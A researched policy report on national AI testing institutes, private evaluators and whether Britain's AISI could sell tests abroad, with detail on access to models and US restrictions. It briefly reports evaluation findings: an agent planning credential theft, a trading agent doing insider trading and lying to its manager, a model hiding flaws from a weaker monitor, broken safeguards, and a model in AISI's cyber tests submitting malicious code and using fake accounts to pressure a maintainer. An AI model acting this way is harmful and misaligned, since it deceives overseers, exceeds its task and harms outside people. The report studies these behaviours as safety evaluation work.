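# Government AI evaluation services and private third-party auditing

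## Who tests AI systems and what their results mean

AI testing assesses what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards against misuse work. Developers test their own models. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that also test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. These institutes are mostly publicly funded and need developers' agreement to access unreleased models. A private testing sector of non-profits, specialist companies and audit firms has developed alongside them.

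A public institute with scarce skills might sell its tests to foreign governments and companies. What a test result means partly determines whether those buyers should trust it and whether private firms could do the testing just as well. People in the field use the terms loosely, so this section defines them first.

### From evaluation to accreditation

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves. In an early evaluation, Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions. It reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). These results measure the models' knowledge but don't establish whether it is adequate, because the evaluation set no standard for how much microbiology a model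 ought to know.

In an audit, the auditor checks a company, process or system against stated criteria and gives a reasoned opinion on whether it meets them. Suppose a developer's written policy requires extra safeguards on any model that scores above 50% on a particular evaluation. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the evaluation properly, whether the model scored above 50% and, if so, whether the safeguards were in place. The evaluation would be one piece of evidence, alongside documents and interviews.

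Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. The certifier bases this statement on an audit, a set of tests or both, and needs an existing standard to certify against. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing, inspection or certification body is competent and impartial for a stated scope of work. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it. AI assurance covers all the work that gives others grounds to trust an AI system.

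An accredited certificate is therefore only as good as the audit behind it, which depends on the quality of its evidence and criteria. Most AI evaluations stand alone. An accreditation body can also accredit a laboratory to run a particular test, even if the test doesn't lead to a certificate.

Confusing accreditation with certification has practical consequences. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS then "certify" (in this report's terms, accredit) the firms that meet them. A buyer who hired one of those firms would know it was competent to test AI systems, but would learn about a particular system only after the firm had tested it.

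A developer that tests its own model makes a first-party assessment, and a customer that tests a model before buying it makes a second-party one. A third-party assessor is neither the developer nor the buyer. Governments don't fit neatly into these categories because they both buy and test AI. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gave one British department responsibility for both AISI and the adoption of AI across the civil service. When AISI tests a model that ministries later buy, it is a third party to the public but something close to a second party to the ministries.

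### The public institutes

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified it by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. Three months after its launch, it had two dozen researchers. By July 2026, according to DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that housed it, the institute had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models, and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million.

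The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as a directorate of DSIT, so it has no legal identity separate from the ministry. A foreign customer who bought a test would be contracting with the British government, though it is somewhat unclear which department would sign. The Cabinet Office announced in July 2026 that it would take over AISI as the government redistributed DSIT's functions, but the institute's website still placed it in DSIT at the end of November, when de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors.

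AISI is not a regulator and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, has no legal power to make a company share a model. Problems at AISI can also interrupt its testing. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume.

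CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. By autumn 2026, official and press accounts were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese article drawing on Reuters. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to work under the White House's science and cyber chiefs. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and no longer published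 its research.

Government bodies that evaluate AI systems cooperate through a network that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It now goes by the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is a forum for cooperation among governments. Membership does not accredit a member's testers as competent, and members are not obliged to accept one another's results.

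### The private evaluators

Private evaluators sell different services and can support different conclusions. Non-profit research groups such as METR and Redwood Research study dangerous AI capabilities and methods for controlling AI systems. In work that AISI showed at the 2023 summit, METR told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details and gave it no other instruction. The agent planned the attack. In one run, it researched the student accurately and drafted a plausible email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Redwood had a capable model write code with deliberate flaws and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time.

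Specialist companies do similar technical work commercially. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the British ones, in a sector they estimate at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. For the same summit, Apollo built a simulated trading firm and gave an AI agent an insider tip after telling it that insider trading was illegal. The agent bought the stock 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about why. Faculty worked with AISI on breaking models' safeguards. Basic prompting broke them immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. AISI relied on private testers from its first months, and although the models in all these experiments are long out of date, this division of labour has lasted.

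Accredited audit firms have a different background, in checking quality systems and information security. Schellman, an American firm, and BSI, the commercial certifier that is also Britain's national standards body, both certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. Their auditors are trained to examine organisations, and few could run Apollo's experiment. Apollo's result does not certify anything. The AI Safety Institute called it a demonstration of a single example, which could not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

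### Three results and what they support

A certificate has the most settled meaning of these results. A company that wants certification under ISO/IEC 42001 chooses and pays an accredited firm, whose auditors examine the company's management system: its policies, who is responsible for what, how it assesses risks, and whether it keeps records and corrects its mistakes. Schellman certified Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under this standard in January 2025. A reader can take the certificate to mean that a competent outside body checked the system and found that it met the standard. But a company with an impeccable risk process can still build a dangerous model, and the auditors need not have checked whether its models would help somebody plan a cyberattack.

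A developer that hires a non-profit evaluator chooses its own assessor and compensates it with money, free access or both. The terms of the engagement determine which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and how much of the report the public can read. An evaluator that sees the model do something dangerous has strong evidence of that ability, but failing to see it is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the Institute's testers have "a long way to go" before they could claim to draw out nearly everything a determined user might get from a model. The same caution applies to a non-profit group with fewer staff. If the evaluator was free to publish unwelcome results, a reader can conclude that the tested version showed at least the reported abilities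 under the test conditions.

Under voluntary agreements, AISI selects the models it thinks are riskiest, based on signs such as the amount of computing used in training, and the developer decides whether to give it access. British taxpayers fund the testing. AISI looks at a few severe dangers, including chemical, biological and cyber misuse, agents that act without much human oversight, and safeguards that fail.

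The depth of testing varies. AISI's *Early lessons* sets out three tiers, which it calls an ideal still in progress. Automated tests take a few days and can cover many areas, but with low confidence. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend one or two weeks probing the model by hand. The most serious cases get several weeks of work by outside experts and sometimes a human uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as a search engine. "AISI tested it" could refer to any of these tiers, so a foreign buyer would want to know which.

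AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the tests, and it publishes only selected results. Readers of a published result can reasonably believe that capable people with no interest in selling the model tested it for certain severe dangers and found what they report, but readers usually cannot check how the tests were done.

### Whether AISI certifies anything

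In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". *Early lessons*, a post also published before the institute changed its name, gave the reason: the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification. AISI did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers, took no responsibility for their release decisions, and described itself as a secondary check. Commentators sometimes say that AISI refuses to issue "stamps" of safety. This is a fair paraphrase, but the word "stamps" comes from Buckley (2024), *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, a summary for the trade association techUK.

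AISI has declined to certify models as safe and does not appear to have changed its mind, though it has started work on standards. In 2024 it said that the field had virtually no established standards of best practice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers write some, and hopes that these could later inform formal technical standards, but says that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements. In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British AI minister promised AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards (Narayan, 2026). None of this amounts to certifying models, though a standard would make it possible for AISI or another body to do so.

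### Whether any institute charges

There is no public sign that any institute in the network charges for its tests. The evidence is strongest for AISI, which lists its resources as government funding, public computing and privileged access to models, and does not mention fees. The evidence is weaker for CAISI and the smaller members, where an occasional charge to a domestic company could easily go unnoticed. Developers do contribute in kind, most obviously by giving AISI access to unreleased models without a legal duty to do so. HM Treasury also expects a separate British body, its new AI Biosecurity Lab, to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

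## What a national institute could sell, and the case for selling it

No institute appears to charge for AI tests today, so a paid service would have to build on work that institutes now do for free. AISI is the obvious candidate to offer one. It could sell foreign clients four services, which differ in who would buy them and whose permission AISI would need.

### Four services

| Service | Likely buyer | What the buyer receives | What the institute must already have |
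|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a frontier model | A foreign government that cannot see the model before release | A confidential report on dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Access to the model, the developer's consent to share results, secure computing, specialists in cyber, chemical and biological threats |
| Testing a deployed system | A foreign agency, or a company such as a bank or grid operator | A report on how one system behaves in real use, with faults to fix | The client's data and cooperation, knowledge of its sector and language |
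| Supplying tools and training | A new national institute, a regulator or an audit firm | Software, test sets, courses, help in setting up a laboratory | Working tools, good documentation, staff who can teach |
| Checking other testers' work | A government that relies on private testers, or the testers themselves | A judgement on whether a tester's methods and results hold up | Reference tests with known answers, a name for competence, no rival business of its own |

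A frontier model is the same in every country, so AISI would do the expensive work once, and selling the report to twenty governments would cost it little more than selling it to one. But AISI already publishes selected results, so a foreign ministry would be paying for the unpublished ones, such as how the safeguards failed or how much the model helped with one step in making a pathogen. The developer and Britain's security agencies would be least willing to share those details abroad.

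A deployed system is a model plus the instructions, data, software and people around it, so testers have to do most of the work again for each client. A model that AISI found hard to misuse could still give bad advice in a hospital's triage service. Access is easier here because the client controls the system, though not always the underlying model. But AISI has little track record in testing deployed systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the institute's scope as the security risks of advanced AI and developers' evaluations, and contrasts this with assurance across the whole AI supply chain.

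Public laboratories do get such work. British police hired the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, according to *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory then subcontracted a private company. A foreign agency with the same need could hire the company directly.

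AISI has already given away its best-known tool, Inspect, which is open-source software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that independent evaluators and several other national institutes use it. Nobody will pay for a program they can download for free, so AISI could instead sell teaching, support and private test sets. Test sets are awkward to sell because each extra buyer makes a leak to developers more likely, and a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass.

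To check other testers, AISI could rerun a sample of a firm's tests, or give several firms the same model with planted faults and compare what they find. It would not need a developer's permission for the second if it used a freely downloadable model. An official interviewed by Karner and colleagues described a similar arrangement for defence, in which the government sets the criteria, contractors test against them, and the government then validates the system. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims now rest on tests by developers or by vendors they choose. Britain already has an accreditation body, UKAS, so AISI would contribute technical judgement. It would lose much of its credibility as a judge if it sold the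 same tests as the firms it was checking.

### Who would pay

The argument for selling any of this to foreign clients needs four premises:

1. Foreign governments or companies want the service enough to pay for it.
2. The institute can provide it better than the alternatives.
3. The institute is free to use its access, staff and methods for paying clients.
4. The income or influence is worth more than the work its staff would otherwise do.

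*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the UK could become a global leader in "exporting AI assurance", which would bring both growth and influence over AI development. The committee was writing about the whole country, including start-ups, so a contract won by a private British tester would serve its purpose as well as one won by AISI, and perhaps better.

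There is some evidence that governments need outside evaluators. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, argues that governments will want an independent appraisal when the next AI scare comes, and that London is for now the best place to get one. Drawing on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers in British defence, security and policing, Karner and colleagues found that agencies use outside testers because they lack skills and resources, want an independent view, and sometimes expect a better price. Many ministries abroad are presumably shorter of AI specialists than the British armed forces are.

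Governments that need testing may still not buy it, however. Those with the most money to spend on testing tend to have testers already, including AISI's nine fellow founders of the international network, and those without testers are often poorer. Karner and colleagues also found that bodies with strong expertise do most of their testing in-house, and that thin budgets and slow procurement hold back the rest. National pride and security also matter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that some uses of AI in critical infrastructure will require "sovereign assurance", meaning testing by domestic firms. If that is right for Britain, it is also right for France and Japan, and a British institute would be excluded from such work there.

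A government can have its own institute and still lack access to the models. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. (Tomsmilton runs a Sheffield company that works on verification and admits to "talking our own book".) A rich government with excellent testers might therefore pay AISI for results on a model those testers cannot access. This is the most plausible foreign demand for AISI's work, though there is no public sign that any government has placed such an order.

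### What goes into the $276 billion

Advocates of British assurance often point to the size of the market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention projections for the global industry as high as $276 billion by 2030. They link to *Assuring growth*, a policy memo by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), whose number comes from modelling by the venture firm Juniper Ventures. In that model, the market grows to that figure from $1.6 billion in 2023, slightly more than doubling every year.

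Most of that market is for products other than testing. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways list five areas: techniques for aligning AI systems with developers' goals, security for AI systems and the hardware they run on, tools for auditing AI, tools for managing its risks, and digital authentication, such as ways to mark AI-generated content. They say these technologies do not yet exist at scale. The forecast is therefore a guess about future products, many of them software and hardware that a testing institute would not make.

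Forecasts for AI security alone are far smaller. Gartner (2026) puts the market for securing AI at almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The research firm Dell'Oro expects nearly $8 billion by 2030, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. The definitions differ, so these figures don't refute the headline forecast. But if each of the five areas reached $8 billion, the total would be $40 billion, about a seventh of that forecast.

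The British estimates have a firmer base. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which used analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics, found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK. They produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, roughly what firms earn minus what they buy in from others. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. The firms' products include consulting, training and help with procedures as well as technical tests. So "over £1 billion a year" is a fair figure for assurance in the broad sense, but independent testing is only part of it. The data are also old for this field. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, records a £159,725 contract with Frontier Economics for work on AI assurance, which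 appears to be this study and ended in March 2024.

For the future there are three British numbers, and people mix them up:

- £6.53 billion of value added by 2035. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains that this simply extends the growth rate of the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers remain. It works out at about 18% a year.
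- £18.8 billion of value added by 2035. The UK government's roadmap says the market could pass this level if the country removes barriers to widespread AI adoption. It shows no working. Growth would have to average about 30% a year.
- £18 billion of revenue by 2030. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways get this by giving Britain 8.5% of the $276 billion, because 8.5% was roughly its share of the world cybersecurity market in 2022. They present it as an illustration.

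The roadmap's figure of nearly £20 billion a year for the assurance market is for 2035, as Karner and colleagues report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri misdate it to 2030, which would require the market to grow by more than 60% a year from 2024. Even the later date is ambitious. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the value added of the entire British AI sector at £11.8 billion in that year, so assurance alone would have to overtake the whole 2024 sector. That is not absurd, since the sector doubled in a year, but the roadmap's figure is a conditional hope.

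A state institute could sell only part of this, namely independent testing, some training and the checking of testers. It would not make authentication software or secure chips, and it has no obvious reason to advise companies on their paperwork, which consultants already do. None of the forecasts includes an estimate of what foreign governments would spend on the services it could sell.

The institute's own size would limit its sales more than the market would. AISI has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, or up to £660,000 per technical employee, though this figure is crude because the budget pays for more than testing. If ten of those employees worked full time for foreign clients and AISI charged their full cost, it would take in about £6.6 million a year, which is a tenth of its budget and well under 1% of today's British market. If AISI earned its entire budget in fees,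 it would hold about 0.03% of a $276 billion market.

The government's plans for growth rely on private firms. The roadmap promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to build a profession of AI assurers. The government launched the consortium with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, whose memo is behind the most quoted forecast, wanted AISI to fund the industry by spending £10 million of its budget on seed grants for research into assurance technology, and their memo never treats AISI as a seller of assurance.

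### Whose advantage, and whose permission

AISI's claim to do better than the alternatives rests on its staff, three years of testing experience, close ties to Britain's security agencies and early access to unreleased models. Early access is the hardest of these for a competitor to copy, but also the least secure. In autumn 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI, and reversed itself only in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A foreign client subscribing to pre-release reports would have learned that Washington could suspend those reports.

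An institute can do useful work without access to models before release. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) recently compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on cyber tasks. It found that they performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government judging how soon criminals will have a given hacking ability could use that estimate. AISI needed nobody's consent to produce it, but a private firm wouldn't either. AISI's position is exclusive mainly where it depends on a developer's goodwill, and a good company can compete on the rest. The exception is knowledge from the security agencies, such as which steps in an attack are hard for real adversaries, which companies could not match but governments do not sell freely.

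Developers' permission is a harder problem than AISI's skill. Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models for public safety. A company could stop providing access if it discovered that AISI was selling what it learned to foreign ministries, some of them the company's own prospective customers. That would harm AISI's work for Britain as well as its export business, so the risk is much more serious than that of a failed product.

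AISI could ask for the developer's approval before each sale. A developer might welcome one trusted test that many governments accept if the alternative is a separate test for each government. Secure enclaves can help with confidentiality, because they let a tester work on a model while both sides keep their secrets. The roadmap mentions a pilot of such enclaves by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But a developer with the right to approve each sale could also decide which governments see unfavourable results, and a buyer would have reason to wonder whether other reports had been withheld from it.

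*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that ministers proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. With that power, AISI might no longer need a developer's goodwill to access a model. But selling abroad what the state had obtained by compulsion at home would be much harder to defend, both to the companies and to the US government. The permission problem mostly disappears for deployed systems, because the paying client can grant access.

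### What the staff would otherwise be doing

In a November 2026 article in *Tech Policy Press*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, consider where AISI should put its effort. They praise the institute's record but think it can no longer count on privileged access, and they see growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They want it to do more than pre-release testing, and one of their proposals is that it anchor the domestic assurance industry. AISI would make Inspect the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new firms and give British ones an advantage, and it would help government buyers set requirements for testing in critical infrastructure. They concede that this goes beyond the remit of a security research body and would require a political decision.

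They would also have AISI lead research on neglected subjects, in partnership with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. One example is AI verification, which means finding ways to prove that developers and states are keeping to an agreement about AI. Another is developing methods to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think AISI would make a good "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

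Neither proposal involves selling tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they call "its most critical asset", and should work only where it adds something unique. They say it should not, for example, become a research funder or lead the public sector's adoption of AI. The same warning applies to selling tests. Testing a foreign bank's chatbot would clearly not add anything unique, but a report on a frontier model that no other foreign government can see might.

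A national institute could not quickly turn an extra million pounds in fees into several more experts in biological risk, because qualified people are scarce. The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays less than the private sector, and the roadmap reports that even assurance firms struggle to find and keep staff with the right skills. AISI also has little spare capacity. After the cyber-testing incident that it reported in August, it had to commit multiple teams to repairing its security, with help from the national cyber agency. If a paying client had had a deadline during that work, AISI would have had to make the client wait or take people off the repair. CAISI has even less spare capacity. Third Way, an American think tank, considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic testing of models in the United States.

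Some paid work would put little strain on staff. Two instructors could teach a course to officials from ten countries, and a report already written for British ministers needs only editing and clearance before it goes to an ally. Charging also discourages casual requests. And AISI might learn from foreign clients, whose languages and infrastructure expose failures that British tests miss. But the sums are small, so the case for selling has to rest on influence, which an institute can also gain without charging.

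### Giving the work away

British public bodies already give away some of their AI tools. Karner and colleagues describe how GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, released Bailo, its software for documenting and reviewing AI models, as open source. AISI has done the same with Inspect and with an Engineering Playbook, which it showed to other members of the international network in Seoul in July 2026. The network finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice at the same time, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. If AISI had charged for Inspect, fewer of these organisations would now run tests in a form that British testers can read and repeat.

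Aid, diplomacy and contributions to the network bring different returns. Aid provides free tests or training to governments that could not pay for them. Because the donor pays and chooses what to give, the recipient may get a course on pathogens when it wanted help with a benefits system. Diplomacy means sharing results with selected allies, much as governments share intelligence, in return for goodwill or something equally sensitive. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Members of the network contribute in kind, so AISI offers tools and experience and gets other institutes' methods in exchange. Charging could damage that exchange, because an institute in Tokyo that had to pay for British results would have good reason to charge for its own.

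Selling has one advantage over the free routes, because a paying client says what it wants and can complain when it doesn't get it. A contract fixes the scope, the date and the remedy. A foreign agency about to rely on a system in its hospitals or power stations needs these terms, and recipients of free work don't have them.

That merit matters most for testing deployed systems, where each job is expensive and serves one client, and least for frontier reports, which cost almost nothing to copy and are worth more to Britain the more allies act on them. But AISI has the least experience in testing deployed systems, which is where private firms have the most. Singapore supports such testing more cheaply. In February 2025, its AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that pairs private assurance providers with organisations using generative AI. The firms do the testing, and the foundation helps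 turn what they learn into common practice.

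## What access a public tester has and how it can lose it

The most exclusive product AISI could sell abroad is a report on a model that other foreign testers cannot see. It can write such reports only while developers give it access to unreleased models. Access can range from an ordinary customer account to the model itself, and the strength of a tester's conclusions depends on the kind of access it gets.

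### Levels of access

A tester with the least access uses the public interface, which is the same website or programming interface (API) that any customer uses. This shows what an ordinary user can get from the product on the day of the test. But if the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking the answer. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The developer can also change the model behind the interface as soon as the next day.

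A developer can go further and supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, for example without the filters that block harmful requests. Testers can then measure the model's underlying ability, which matters because somebody may later find a way round the safeguards. They can also compare the two versions to see how well the safeguards work. If the unfiltered model completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks and the public product completes 3, the safeguards blocked nearly all the harmful tasks the model could otherwise complete, at least against the effort these testers made. A tester with access only to the public product would see just the 3 completed tasks and might conclude that the model is harmless.

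AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An incident during this work led AISI to pause some of its cyber testing. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. This is strong evidence of what the unfiltered model could do in AISI's test environment, but weaker evidence about the filtered product.

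Internal information includes the developer's own test results, descriptions of the training data, records of how the model behaved in use, and details of how the safeguards work. With this information, a tester can check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make a high score an unreliable measure of skill, and whether the version it tested is the one the developer released. Auditors need this access most because they have to judge whether the developer followed its own procedures, which they can't determine by questioning the model.

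Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. A tester who has them can run the model on its own computers, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and study its internal activity. This access supports the strongest conclusions about what a thief could do with the model. A tester with the weights may still lack internal information from the developer. For example, somebody who downloads an open-weight model may know very little about its training data.

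Developers have good reason to guard the weights of closed models. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told *The Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A testing institute with its own copy would give thieves a second target, and AISI has just spent months repairing its security.

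Testers also need time. A tester that gets a model five days before release can do little more than run automated tests, even if its access is otherwise complete.

### What American developers agreed with CAISI

The American institute obtained its access through separate memoranda of understanding that it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, and how the parties would work together on evaluation methods. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety, working closely with its British counterpart. Two years later, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute.

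On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They built on the 2024 agreements, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government could take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gave feedback.

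The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where staff with security clearances can work with state secrets. They could test a model on attack methods that intelligence agencies know about but the public doesn't. But the results may become secret too. CAISI could hardly sell a classified finding to a foreign bank, and would need special arrangements to share one even with an ally.

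CAISI's access is voluntary, like AISI's, but the developers are American companies and the rest of the US government can put pressure on them. CAISI's ties to the rest of government may also limit its independence. Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), whose headline says the arrangement has raised concerns about independence.

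### The June order and the unpublished framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Under that process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. The order rules out reading these provisions as creating mandatory licensing or preclearance.

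The administration asked for 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, and dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. Thirty days is enough for AISI's first two tiers of testing, but it would be tight for a large human uplift study.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports usually count them from public release instead. Developers are to work with the US government to choose those partners, and the order doesn't mention foreign testing institutes. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, it gets a model after the US government does, and the US government has a say in whether it gets one at all.

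The order was nominally voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees, according to an Anthropic statement in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. The directive relied on export controls, which may not fit the case, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The category that would have covered model weights depended on a Biden-era rule that Commerce rescinded in May 2025.

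On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, a White House official told Semafor. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen its details when the White House briefed companies on 4 August. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that more than ten companies attended and that the White House gave the details only to them. The administration did not publish the framework. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), sent the president a letter asking him to do so. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government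 might withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted to know the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

Critics doubt that companies can refuse, and the events of June make that hard to dispute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer has no real room to decline.

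The most important unknown for AISI is whether the framework restricts sharing models with other governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unanswered on 13 October, two days after the press reported that AISI had regained its access.

### How AISI lost its access and regained it

AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so its pre-deployment access has always depended on developers' goodwill. For nearly three years the leading developers cooperated. On 9 September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access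 to more partners in the US and abroad.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *Politico* cited only one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

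The senior US official's explanation was "Because they're American companies". The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official added that this had been US policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with Kelly's report that Anthropic had never left AISI out before. Perhaps nobody had enforced the policy against the British, or perhaps American testers had previously finished early enough for AISI to test the models before release.

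The request concerned the order of testing and did not permanently ban AISI from the models. Its effect varied by model. Once a developer has released a model publicly, AISI can test the public version like anyone else, so a delay means it loses the time before release and possibly access to the version without safeguards. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so AISI had no version to test.

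On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to *The Straits Times*. The public evidence for the reversal is a newspaper report, and AISI has no published agreement to cite if the administration reverses its decision again.

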